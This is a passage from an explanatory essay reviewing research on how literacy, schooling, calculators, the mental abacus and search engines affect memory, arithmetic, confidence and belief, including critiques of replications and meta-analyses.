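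The visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, responded more strongly to writing in people who read better. Written sentences also activated regions that handle speech, and one region responded to spoken sentences about twice as strongly in readers as in illiterate people. Nearly all these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

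Dehaene and colleagues also looked for a downside to literacy. Writing is too recent for a brain area to have evolved for it, so reading must take over tissue that does something else, and that tissue also responds to faces. If the two compete for space, readers might become worse at recognizing people. At the center of the word area, illiterate participants responded more strongly to faces than literate people of similar social standing, but this comparison involved only 10 people in one group and 11 in the other. Across all 63 participants, the trend was weaker and could have been due to chance. At each person's most face-sensitive point nearby, the response to faces did not vary with reading skill, although responses some distance from that point were weaker in better readers.

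Less activity in one patch of the brain does not mean that a person recognizes fewer faces. Dehaene and colleagues did not claim that it did, and left the question to later research.

Later results have mostly been reassuring. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019), Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues scanned adults in northern India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019) reports that there were more than ninety participants. Reading did not reduce the extent of the brain's response to faces or other images. Responses to text and to faces were more alike in readers, which suggests that the two share the same tissue without one displacing the other.

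*Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition* reports a more direct test, which measured recognition itself. Among 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same social background, better readers were also better at recognizing objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. People who learned to read may still have differed in other ways, but if reading seriously damaged object recognition, better readers should have done worse.

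*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* dealt with this last problem by randomly assigning five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the children's brain responses differently, but there was no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to faces or objects. This study has the strongest design of the four, though it covers only the first steps in reading.

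Some of the benefits of literacy have been as hard to confirm as the harm. *How does literacy affect speech processing* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found no stronger response to speech in readers' brains than in non-readers', contrary to the 2010 result, but it did find closer links between brain regions in readers.

Reading seems to have one small perceptual drawback. People naturally treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps them recognize a cup from either side but makes it harder to tell *b* from *d*. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to unlearn this habit. Fernandes (2021) used Latin letters to compare illiterate adults, adults who read only Tamil and adults who read two scripts. When asked whether two letters had the same shape, regardless of which way they faced, the adults who read two scripts were slower with mirrored pairs than with identical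 ones. Those who read only Tamil did not show this full effect, and Fernandes concludes that a script with mirrored letters is the strongest influence. The drawback therefore depends on the script, and the readers who have it are also better at noticing which way a letter faces.

### Schooling and IQ scores

The effect of school that Scribner and Cole found among the Vai also appears in much larger studies. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and municipalities made the change in different years. Brinch and Galloway used this as a natural experiment in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*. The military tested nearly all young men at about 19, so Brinch and Galloway could compare men from municipalities that had just made the change with men of the same age from municipalities that had not. Their main analysis covers 107,223 men born between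 1950 and 1958.

The reform raised the average score by 0.6 IQ points. This looks tiny, but most boys were already staying at school beyond the seventh year, so the reform added only 0.16 years to the average education. Dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of a full extra year:

0.603 / 0.163 = 3.7 IQ points

IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of 15, so this is an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations for each year of schooling. The uncertainty range is roughly 2 to 5.5 points. A plain comparison of men with more and less education gives a higher figure, 5 points a year, presumably because brighter boys stay at school longer.

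Brinch and Galloway checked whether scores were already rising faster in the municipalities that adopted the reform early. They repeated the analysis as if each municipality had adopted it two years earlier or two years later than it did, and found no significant effect in either case. When they included the boys who just missed the full reform, some of whom had already received part of it, the estimate fell to 2.4 points per extra year of schooling. The extra schooling came at ages 14 to 16 and the test at about 19, so the gain had lasted about three years for boys who left school at 16.

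Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob reached a similar result in 2018 when they pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. An extra year of school raised IQ scores by 1 to 5 points, depending on the research design, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. Some of the studies followed the same people and adjusted for their earlier scores. Others used changes in the law, as in Norway.

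This gain should not be counted as a benefit of writing, even though school would hardly be possible without it. The Norwegian boys had already had seven years of school and could read before the reform affected them. The reform gave them two more years of mathematics, science, languages and sitting tests, and it also changed the curriculum. Brinch and Galloway note that part of the gain may come from better teaching rather than more of it. A small comparison among the Vai separates schooling from knowledge of the local script. Test scores were higher among people who had gone to school without learning the script, but not among those who knew the script and had not gone to school.

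A higher IQ score also does not prove that reasoning has improved in general. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examines whether schooling raises general ability or only the specific skills that schools teach and IQ tests include. Brinch and Galloway could not distinguish between these possibilities in their Norwegian data because they had only one overall score for each man.

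### Forgetting how to write characters

Keyboards have given people in China and Japan a reason to worry about losing the ability to write by hand. A person who types English still spells out each word. Most people who type Chinese enter the pronunciation in Latin letters and pick the right character from a list, so they practice recognizing characters but not producing them. Many find that they know which character they want and could easily read it, but can't write it by hand. The Chinese expression for this means "take pen, forget character", and researchers call it character amnesia.

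Newspapers usually quote a survey in which 83 percent of 2,072 people told the *China Youth Daily* that they had problems writing characters (eCampus News, *Wired youth forget how to write in China and Japan*, 2010). That 83 percent could include people who forget only one rare character a year. *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese "Character Amnesia"* (2019) argues that most of the evidence up to then was unreliable or did not measure what it was supposed to.

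*Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to measure character amnesia systematically, using a large database of handwriting. About 42 percent of the characters were forgotten by at least one writer, but amnesia occurred on only about 6 percent of attempts. The second figure is the better guide to daily life. At that rate, a person writing by hand would get stuck on roughly one character in seventeen, and on fewer if the text used mostly common characters.

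It is harder to say how much of this is due to keyboards. Characters take years to learn, and people forget them easily without practice. According to Language Log's *Character amnesia yet again*, Rulan Chao Pian, a Harvard professor, often forgot characters at the blackboard more than half a century ago, long before people typed Chinese on computers. In a dictation test of 84 Chinese speakers in the Pacific Northwest, age, time lived in the United States and preferred typing method predicted how many characters people forgot, but how often they wrote by hand or typed did not. Disuse is still the most plausible explanation, because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating how often they do something.

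Huang and colleagues had no comparable figure from before keyboards, so the 6 percent measures how often people forget now, not how much they have lost. The loss is also narrow, because people who forget how to write a character can still read it and can type it on a phone in a second. Adults who once wrote the character hundreds of times have probably lost only what the Bjorks call retrieval strength, unlike children who type from an early age and never learn to write it.

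## Classroom trials of calculators

Calculators are easier to study than writing, because researchers can give them to one class, keep them from another with the same lessons, and then test both without calculators. In 1974 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged American schools to use them, although a machine that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide still cost nearly $50. Prices fell so quickly that within a few years virtually every American home had one. But in 1982 fewer than one in five elementary teachers let students use calculators in mathematics lessons, and opponents insisted that the machines lowered scores on standardized tests.

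By 2000 researchers had published more than 120 studies of how calculators affect students. Ray Hembree, a doctoral student of Donald Dessart, combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1982, and the two published the results in 1986. Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000) updated this work with 307 results from 53 studies, and a 2003 journal version covered 54 studies. Dessart also supervised Ellington, who used Hembree's method. The two syntheses therefore share any weaknesses of that method, though they draw on different decades.

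### Scores with and without the calculator

The studies in both syntheses compared students who used calculators in class with students who learned the same material without them. Some studies let the calculator group use calculators on the final test, which measures assisted performance, while others had the group work by hand, which measures unaided ability. Hembree and Ellington treated these two kinds of test separately.

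Hembree found that students of low and average ability did better at computation and problem solving when they had calculators in the test. When they took the test without calculators, average students who had used them in class still did better than those who hadn't, while weak and strong students did about the same whether or not they had. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, where calculators made students worse at computation by hand.

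American children at that age are usually learning to multiply and divide large numbers on paper, so the exception fits Krakauer's prediction that a tool does more harm if people get it before they have learned the skill. The exception could also be due to chance, since examining many grades separately is likely to turn up a bad result in one of them. Brian Smith's smaller synthesis of 1997 found no significant effect in grades four to six. For mixed-ability classes from kindergarten to fifth grade, Ellington found a slight advantage in basic skills by hand (0.07), too small to distinguish from zero. Both results combine several grades, so neither rules out harm in a single grade.

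These are Ellington's main averages, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the calculator group did better.

| Skill and students | Tested by hand | Tested with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low ability | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Computation, mixed ability | 0.08 (may be zero) | 0.32 |
| Computation, high ability | −0.31 (results vary too much to test) | included in the row above |
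| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 (may be zero) | 0.16 for mixed ability, 0.38 for high ability |
| Problem solving | 0.12 | 0.20 for mixed ability, grades 6 to 12 |

The mixed-ability result for computation by hand is the most reassuring in the table. Its margin of error runs from −0.01 to 0.18, so the average loss that opponents had expected was probably very small or absent at the end of the course.

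The gain for weaker students is less certain. Ellington had eight results for these students' computation by hand and dropped the lowest, −1.09, as an outlier. The other seven range from −0.88 to 0.59. The unweighted average of all eight is slightly below zero, so the figure of 0.30 depends on dropping that result and giving some studies more weight than others.

Ellington raises the possibility that calculators held back strong students' arithmetic on paper. The ten results for these students range from −1.33 to 0.54. The dissertation's general conclusion is nevertheless that students of all ability levels keep their paper-and-pencil skills. Graphing calculators, which can also plot equations, had an average effect of −0.27 on computation by hand. That average comes from only four results, and at least two of them are also among the ten for strong students, so the two findings are not independent.

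All these trials tested the use of calculators in lessons. By the 1980s, students in the comparison classes had calculators at home too, so the trials can't show how well either group would have calculated if calculators hadn't existed.

### Months after the lessons

Very few of these researchers tested their students again later, still without calculators. Of Ellington's 307 results, only four measure how well students retained basic skills on such a test. All four are slightly negative, ranging from −0.10 to −0.23 and averaging −0.14. If calculators made no difference, four independent results would all be negative about one time in sixteen. The margin of error for the average runs from a loss of 0.39 to a gain of 0.11, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a loss that a school would care about.

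Five more results, averaging 0.39, come from later tests that students took with calculators, so they don't measure unaided skill. Ellington found no later tests of problem solving that students took without calculators.

There is even less evidence on transfer, meaning whether students can apply what they learned to other areas of mathematics. Ellington had only three results, all from tests taken with calculators, and could not analyze them. The synthesis therefore does not show whether calculators weaken reasoning in general or free students to think about harder problems.

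Teachers can therefore be fairly confident that using calculators in class won't lower an ordinary student's score on a written test that term. The best-known reassuring evidence in this field provides little information about effects in later years.

### Arithmetic across generations

National assessments can show long-term changes that individual trials can't, because they test successive groups of children over the decades in which calculators became common. Some of the most useful come from the Netherlands, where sixth graders' performance on complex division fell sharply between 1987 and 2004. A thesis summary from the graduate school IOPS (2016) describes a two-decade decline in multiplication and division with larger numbers, such as 56 × 23 and 544 ÷ 34.

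The thesis, by Marije Fagginger Auer, links the decline to a change in how children worked. Fewer wrote their calculations down, and more tried to do them in their heads, which is less accurate. Leiden University's *Improving maths in sixth graders* (2016) reports that weaker students did better when they had to write their work down, and that after training they more often chose to do so. Part of the decline may therefore come from children choosing mental calculation when they could have done better on paper, and that choice is easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

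Calculators could have contributed to children writing less down. A child who expects to use a machine for 544 ÷ 34 has little reason to master a long written procedure, and a school has less reason to spend weeks on it. But Dutch schools also reformed mathematics teaching in this period, putting less weight on standard written procedures and more on students' own methods. The reform alone could explain the change. Calculators may also have helped bring about the reform, since reformers could argue that nobody would need long division at work.

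Fagginger Auer also compared teachers' reports of their instruction with their students' strategies, and found that teachers had only limited influence on whether children wrote their work down. This doesn't rule out an effect of the reform, because all these teachers were working after it had begun. To separate the effects of the reform from those of calculators, researchers would need something like the Norwegian school reform, which reached different towns in different years, but calculators became cheap almost everywhere at about the same time.

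Evidence from other countries has similar problems. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites studies that found weaker mathematical skills among psychology undergraduates in 2002 than in 1992, and less fluent arithmetic among young Canadian adults in 2005 than in 1993. When more people go to university, undergraduates' average skill can fall without any individual getting worse at arithmetic. The paper also cites studies, most of them later than Ellington's, that associate heavier calculator use with weaker mathematics. People who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator, so the association would exist even if calculators did no damage.

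The Dutch decline is the strongest sign here of a lasting change between generations, but it concerns a narrow skill, and nobody has shown how much of it calculators caused.

### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Mental arithmetic is useful even to people who own a calculator, because it helps them notice when they have pressed the wrong key. LaCour and colleagues studied this by programming an on-screen calculator to make mistakes. The researchers told students they were helping to test a tutoring program.

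In the first experiment, 120 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette got a calculator that added 15 percent to two of its six answers. For one problem, students had to work out either how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994 or just 1,994 minus 1,942. The calculator displayed 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for this problem did either, as did 8 of 109 on a harder problem, 6,766 divided by 12. When invited to comment at the end, four of the 120 students mentioned a suspicion.

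The second experiment, at Texas Tech University, raised the error to 120 percent, which made the grandmother 114. This time 53 of 87 calculator users showed suspicion, but only 16 of 110 did on the division problem. The researchers also added errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 42 of 72 users reacted. When it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, 26 of 99 did, although half of a number below one can't be more than one.

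Perhaps the students didn't care, since they were taking part for course credit. In the third experiment, the researchers offered gift cards to some of the top performers. Students in this experiment scored higher on a separate numeracy test than those in the earlier ones (*d* = 0.48), so the prize probably made them try harder. But it didn't make them clearly more suspicious. On the grandmother problem 53 of 96 reacted, and on the division problem 28 of 94 did.

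In all three experiments, students who scored higher on numeracy were more likely to catch the errors. They were no less likely to use the calculator. At least when the errors were large, students also noticed them more often if the problem was about a grandmother than if it was a bare subtraction, presumably because they know how long people live.

These experiments measure how well people check a calculator's answers, but they can't show that calculators make people careless. The researchers didn't assign a comparison group to do the same problems by hand, and people may be just as slow to notice their own slips on paper. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before working it out. The link with numeracy is only a correlation, but it suggests that supervising a calculator takes some of the skill that the calculator replaces. If so,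 a drop in unaided arithmetic would make assisted performance less reliable too, and this would go unnoticed as long as neither the calculator nor its user made a mistake.

### The mental abacus

An abacus does the same job as a simple calculator, but children who train on one can learn to calculate without it. Each column of beads stands for a place value (ones, tens, hundreds and so on), and the user calculates by moving beads. Later the children picture the beads and move them in their minds. Experts at this technique, called mental abacus, dominate international calculation contests.

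Frank and Barner (2011), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who used the technique. The results suggest that the children hold the abacus in visual memory as a series of separate columns. Processing words while calculating disrupted untrained people but had relatively little effect on the children, who seem to have learned to calculate without relying on language.

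Experts may simply be people with a gift for numbers who chose to train. *Learning mathematics in a visuospatial format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a three-year trial that tested whether ordinary children could learn the technique. The researchers worked at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, and randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven, to three extra hours a week of either abacus training or ordinary mathematics. The abacus lessons began with real beads and moved on to imagined ones.

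After three years, the abacus group was well ahead in arithmetic (*d* = 0.60, interval 0.30 to 0.89). Its advantage was smaller on two standardized mathematics tests (0.24 and 0.13), and neither difference was clearly above zero. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than most calculator studies provide for any effect, because the comparison group spent just as many hours on mathematics.

The abacus group did not become better thinkers in general. They were no better at abstract reasoning (−0.14) or mentally rotating shapes (−0.06), and about the same in spatial working memory (0.05), the ability to remember locations for a few seconds. Their verbal working memory was somewhat higher (0.26), but the margin of error included zero. They had pulled ahead on both kinds of memory in the first year, mostly before they began mental work, but the other children later largely caught up.

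Spatial working memory at the start did affect who gained. Barner and colleagues split the children into halves that could remember, on average, about 3.7 and 1.9 locations. Only the upper half gained more in arithmetic from the abacus than from ordinary lessons. Children in the lower half did about as well with the abacus as the comparison group.

The technique also takes time to learn. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) tested it with American first and second graders and found no significant advantage in computation or cognitive abilities. The Indian trial tested the children at the end of each school year while training continued, so it can't show how long the skill lasts once lessons stop.

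The contrast with calculators may partly reflect what Krakauer calls transparency, since an abacus shows every step of a sum and a calculator shows only the result. But the Indian children learned to use a mental abacus partly because their teachers spent much of the later training making them work without the physical one.

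## Laboratory experiments on search engines

Unlike calculators, which carry out procedures, search engines take over remembering facts. When psychologists began to study this in the 2000s, nearly every student they could recruit already used Google, so they couldn't compare classes with and without it, as researchers had done with calculators. Instead, they ran laboratory experiments, which typically last less than an hour.

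Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner started the debate in 2011 when they published *Google Effects on Memory*, a report of four experiments, in *Science*. Wegner had earlier proposed that people who live or work together divide up what they need to remember, which he called transactive memory. One partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of bills, and each only needs to know whom to ask. Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the internet had become this kind of partner for everyone.

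### The four experiments of 2011

The first experiment tested whether a hard question makes people think of computers. Students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions. Then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, they saw words in blue or red and pressed a key to indicate the color. People are slower at this when the word is on their mind, because its meaning distracts them. The students took longer to identify the color of computer words such as "Google" than of unrelated words such as "Target", especially after hard questions.

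The other three experiments dealt with memory. Students typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. In the second experiment, the researchers told some students that the computer would save what they typed and told others that it would erase it. Those who expected erasure later recalled more of the statements. In the third, students learned after typing each statement whether the computer had saved or erased it. They then reread the statements, some of which had been altered, and were better at telling whether a statement had changed when they believed it had been erased.

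In the fourth experiment, the computer put each statement in one of six folders with names like "Facts" and "Items". Students remembered the folder more often than the statement. Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign of transactive memory, since the students knew where to look but not what they would find. But the comparison is uneven because a student who guesses the folder will be right about one time in six, but can't guess a whole statement, such as one about the dialing code for Antarctica.

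None of the students searched for anything. The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that the memory experiments didn't involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten the statements just as easily after writing them in a notebook or telling them to a friend.

### Which result failed to replicate

In 2018 a large team reported trying to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from Sparrow's paper. The team reproduced 13 of the results, but not Sparrow's. Journalists often present this as a failure to reproduce the memory result. The Hechinger Report, for example, describes students forgetting facts they thought they had saved, then cites the 2018 article as evidence that other researchers couldn't replicate the effect.

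In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated the first experiment to report a significant effect when a paper contained several. In Sparrow's paper this was the color-naming task, so they did not test memory. They tested 104 people, found no significant effect, and added more for a total of 234. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, the pooled result pointed in the same direction as the original, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 45 percent of the time even if hard questions had no effect.

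Sparrow later objected to several details of the replication. The original students had memorized a new six-digit number for every word, while the replicators gave theirs one number for a whole block of words. Sparrow also thought the computer words had become obsolete since the original experiment in 2006. Camerer and colleagues had asked for the materials beforehand and received no reply. They considered it implausible that the change to the memory load explained the failure, though they couldn't rule it out. They had also planned for too few participants, because the original paper reported 46 when there were 69. This gave them about an 81 percent chance of detecting an effect half the original size, instead of the 90 percent they intended.

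Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment in Berlin with changes to address these objections. The new version used a different number for every word and an updated list that included "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", which 31 other people had rated as strongly related to the internet. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words, so the predicted delay did not appear. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Hesselmann tested 117 people but analyzed only the 89 aged 44 or under, which was not the original plan. Including everyone strengthened the evidence against the effect.

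Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The main result rested on a comparison of "Google" and "Yahoo" with "Target" and "Nike", and the original paper does not explain the choice of these four words. Each student saw each word only once after the hard questions and once after the easy ones, so the measurements were very noisy. The color-naming effect is probably either much smaller than the original report suggested or not real.

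This matters less for memory than the headlines implied. Even a solid color-naming effect would show only that people think of computers when they don't know an answer. In Hesselmann's study, 57 of the 78 people who answered a question about their habits said they would look up a hard question online, and they showed no color-naming effect either. People can rely on the internet without the word "Google" slowing their color naming.

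### When people forget what they have saved

The result with saved and erased statements also has a mixed record. According to the Hechinger Report, scholars at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to reproduce it. In 2021 Schooler and Storm published a possible explanation. Their participants remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones, but only after a practice round showed them that the computer reliably restored what it had saved. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, they remembered both equally well. A second experiment across ten topics reproduced the effect when saving was reliable.

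People plausibly stop memorizing only once they trust the computer's copy. But a researcher who finds no effect can always say that the participants didn't trust the computer enough, so future studies should measure trust. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* adds that people may not think trivia is worth remembering in the first place.

Related experiments make the basic finding more credible. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff had people copy a pattern and let them look back at it instead of holding it in memory. Those who looked back more finished faster but remembered less of the pattern on a later test. In one experiment, the researchers made some participants look back as much as possible. When these participants didn't know a test was coming, they remembered less than people who chose freely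 and looked back less. When people knew about the test, results were more mixed and much of the loss disappeared.

People seem to choose how much effort to put into remembering. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) compares the loss to what happens when an experimenter tells people they can forget an item, after which they probably stop trying to remember it. The pattern of which items people recall from a list also suggests this. They normally remember the first few items well, having had the most time to rehearse them. When they expect to keep a written copy, they lose much of this advantage but still remember the last items well.

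Students who don't memorize a statement because they believe they can look it up still have the ability to memorize. They can start again as soon as they learn about a test.

### Saving one list to learn another

Forgetting what a computer has stored can help people learn something else. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Stone asked students to study pairs of files, one file at a time. Students saved the first file before moving to the second in half of the pairs, and closed it without saving in the other half. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that students remembered more words from the second file when they had saved the first. The experiment had 20 students, and a separate group of 48 showed the same result.

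The benefit disappeared when the researchers told participants that the saved file might not be accessible later. It also disappeared when the first file contained too little to interfere with memory for the second. Both results fit the idea that saving reduces interference by letting people who trust the copy put the old words out of mind while they study new ones.

The benefit of saving has held up better than the color-naming effect. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reproduced it in three experiments and extended it from words to movements. One of the three also found that people remembered the saved words less well. In another experiment, with printed lists, people learned the second list better after putting the first in a folder than after shredding it. This supports the British Psychological Society's suspicion that the effects come from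 having a copy and have little to do with computers.

These students differ greatly from someone using a search engine because they had already studied the material they saved. People who look up the boiling point of ethanol for the first time have nothing to put out of mind, so the experiments don't support the claim, sometimes made by defenders of the internet, that search frees memory for better things.

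### Learning from a search

*Information without knowledge* (2021) reports five experiments that tested the effects of search engines more directly. According to The Hechinger Report, some participants used Google to find and read a particular web page, such as one about autism treatments on the American Psychological Association's site, and copied its address to prove they had found it. Others were given the same text directly. The searchers scored lower on a quiz afterwards but were at least as confident as the others that they had learned the material.

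The searchers also did worse than people who reached the page through a link, so the problem wasn't reading on a website or finding poor information. The researchers concluded that people store less when they have seen how to find something again, which matches Schooler and Storm's results with saved files. Alternatively, thinking of search terms and scanning results may use attention that would otherwise go to the text.

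People can avoid some of the loss by trying to answer before they search. In *Answer first or Google first?* (2021), participants who tried to solve a programming problem before using Google did better later than those who could search at once. The benefit was larger for people who already knew some programming. In a follow-up study, about four in five participants preferred to search first, even though thinking first improved their recall. Storm told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google retrieve less from their own memory and so miss a chance to learn. This is disuse in the Bjorks' sense, since retrieving a memory makes it easier to retrieve again.

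Searching also seems to encourage more searching. In three experiments by Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017), one group answered hard trivia questions with Google and another answered from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. The people who had used it before were more likely to use it again, even though many of them could probably have answered the easier questions themselves.

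In Krakauer's model, people rely on a tool more as their competence falls. These participants became more reliant within minutes, long before their knowledge could have faded, so reliance can also grow through habit or convenience alone. The model's loop could therefore start before people lose any competence. But the experiments don't show that the extra searching continues the next day. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) describes a study in which people trained on internet searches later felt a stronger impulse to search when they saw a question they couldn't answer, which suggests that the habit can outlast a single task.

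### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Experiments on search have come closer than the studies of literacy to testing Thamus's second prediction, about the show of wisdom without the reality.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had some people look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and the searchers gave themselves higher ratings. They seem to have mistaken having access to answers for knowing them.

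Ratings like these are ambiguous, because a person who says "I could explain that" might mean after looking it up. Adrian Ward reduced this ambiguity in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), which reports eight experiments. People who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions rated their own memory and thinking more highly than people who had relied on what they knew. They also predicted that they would know more on a future test taken without the internet. This second measure asked about unaided ability, and participants overestimated theirs, as Thamus would have expected.

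Ward suggests that speed is part of the reason. Google often returns an answer before people notice that they don't know it, so they never experience the failure to answer that would correct their view of how much they know. Someone who has to walk to a library is unlikely to miss that the answer came from a book.

People also make this error without the internet. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical article on how much people depend on others' knowledge, cites experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a natural phenomenon more highly after learning that experts understood it. They hadn't read the experts' explanation or searched for anything. Search engines may trigger an old habit of treating a community's knowledge as one's own, and they probably give people many more chances to do so.

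A student who overestimates what she knows may stop studying too early, so even brief overconfidence can have practical consequences. But these experiments measured confidence soon after the search, so they don't show whether the overconfidence would last after people saw a few of their own test results.

### Search rankings and opinions

Search engines determine which pages people see first, so they might also influence what people believe. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in 2015 with 4,556 participants from the United States and India, who learned about political candidates through a mock search engine. Some saw results favoring one candidate at the top, while others saw results favoring the opponent. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* summarizes the findings as shifts in the voting preferences of 20 to 80 percent of undecided voters.

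These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, use the same kind of measure and give the numbers behind it. Their first experiment asked people without strong views about artificial intelligence to choose between a favorable and an unfavorable position. They then searched for up to 15 minutes through 30 real web pages, which the researchers had ordered to favor one side. Of the 246 people who saw biased rankings, 124 agreed with the favored side before the search and 155 did afterwards. The result is

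(155 − 124) / 124 = 25 percent

The share of participants on the favored side rose from 50 to 63 percent, so the rankings won over about one person in eight. This is still a large effect for a few minutes of reading, and it could decide a close election if it carried over to real voters. On the same measure, the effect was 31 percent for opinions about fracking and 18 percent for beliefs about whether people are born gay. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, 208 people searched for about four minutes on average, and the figure was 44 percent. Most of that change came from a lower opinion of the other candidate, whose average rating fell from 7.1 to 4.4 out of 10, while the favored candidate's rating barely changed.

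Noticing the bias doesn't seem to protect people. About 38 percent of the participants in the artificial intelligence experiment noticed it. In an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 participants, the 8.6 percent who noticed the bias shifted their views further than everyone else. That may be because people who read more of the results were more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds.

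The experiments probably overstate how much search rankings influence people in daily life. The researchers chose people with weak opinions and gave them a short paragraph about each side. Participants then learned nearly everything else from the mock search engine, whereas voters also hear from friends, newspapers and advertisements for the candidate the ranking disfavors. Epstein and Li reply that a dominant search engine has no competitor to balance it, which is true of search but not of political information as a whole. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports larger shifts when people see similarly biased content more than once, so a short experiment could also understate the effect of months of biased results.

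A change of opinion also doesn't mean that a person's judgment has got worse. Someone who reads four articles against fracking and turns against it has responded to the evidence in a fairly ordinary way. The fault lies in how the evidence was selected. These experiments didn't test whether people had begun to accept weaker arguments.

### Searching to check the news

Schools and media literacy campaigns often tell people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson et al., 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with recent news articles. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article at the same time as the participants.

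In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half of the participants to search before deciding whether an article was true. This raised the rate at which they judged false or misleading articles to be true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent to 36 percent (*d* = 0.12). In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed in the other direction. The second experiment had no group that judged the article twice without searching, so some of this change could come from merely thinking again, but the first experiment doesn't have that problem.

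The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had time to respond, and for articles about COVID-19, a topic reputable outlets had covered heavily. The fifth experiment recorded what people saw on Google. Those whose results included unreliable sources were more likely to believe the false story, while people who saw reliable results were not. Aslett and colleagues think this happens because obscure false stories use distinctive phrases, and searching for such a phrase turns up mostly other sites that repeat the story.

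Searching doesn't always mislead. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already distrusted the videos, and widely discussed claims about the pandemic may have been easier to check than a recent news story. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources. The results mostly suggest that people believe what several sites appear to confirm, which is reasonable unless the sites copy each other.

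People can therefore perform worse with a tool than without it, a possibility that the debate about memory tends to miss. Some of Aslett's participants had the right answer and gave it up after searching online. LaCour's students did much the same when they accepted a calculator's wrong answer, although outside experiments such errors are rare with calculators and common on the internet.

### What the meta-analyses add

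Gong and Yang combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and reported a moderate overall "Google effect". The average effect was 0.91 for cognitive self-esteem, or confidence in one's own mental abilities (margin of error from 0.23 to 1.59), and 0.73 for cognitive load. These estimates are large, but there are good reasons not to rely on them.

The studies measure too many different things for their average to estimate the effect of a search engine on memory, or of any other single cause. Alongside Sparrow's experiments, the literature that Gong and Yang categorize includes work on reading from screens and paper, on whether a nearby smartphone distracts people, and on memory training by smartphone for older adults. The individual effects range from −0.85 to 4.38, and the source cited for the largest is an article about statistical methods in ecology.

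Some of the conclusions don't follow from the analysis either. Gong and Yang write that the effect is more likely on phones than on computers and weaker for people who know more, but neither comparison is among the factors they tested. They also conclude that North Americans are more susceptible than people elsewhere, but their coefficient for North America is negative, which would normally mean a weaker effect than in the comparison region. They excluded unpublished studies and checked for missing negative results only by whether a plot looked roughly symmetrical. I would give the paper's estimate almost no weight, though the paper is a useful guide to the literature.

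Burnett and Richmond's *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) examines how much better people do on memory tasks when they can use an external aid. The benefit was larger when people had to use the aid than when it was optional. It was also larger in studies that tested the same people with and without the aid than in studies that compared separate groups.

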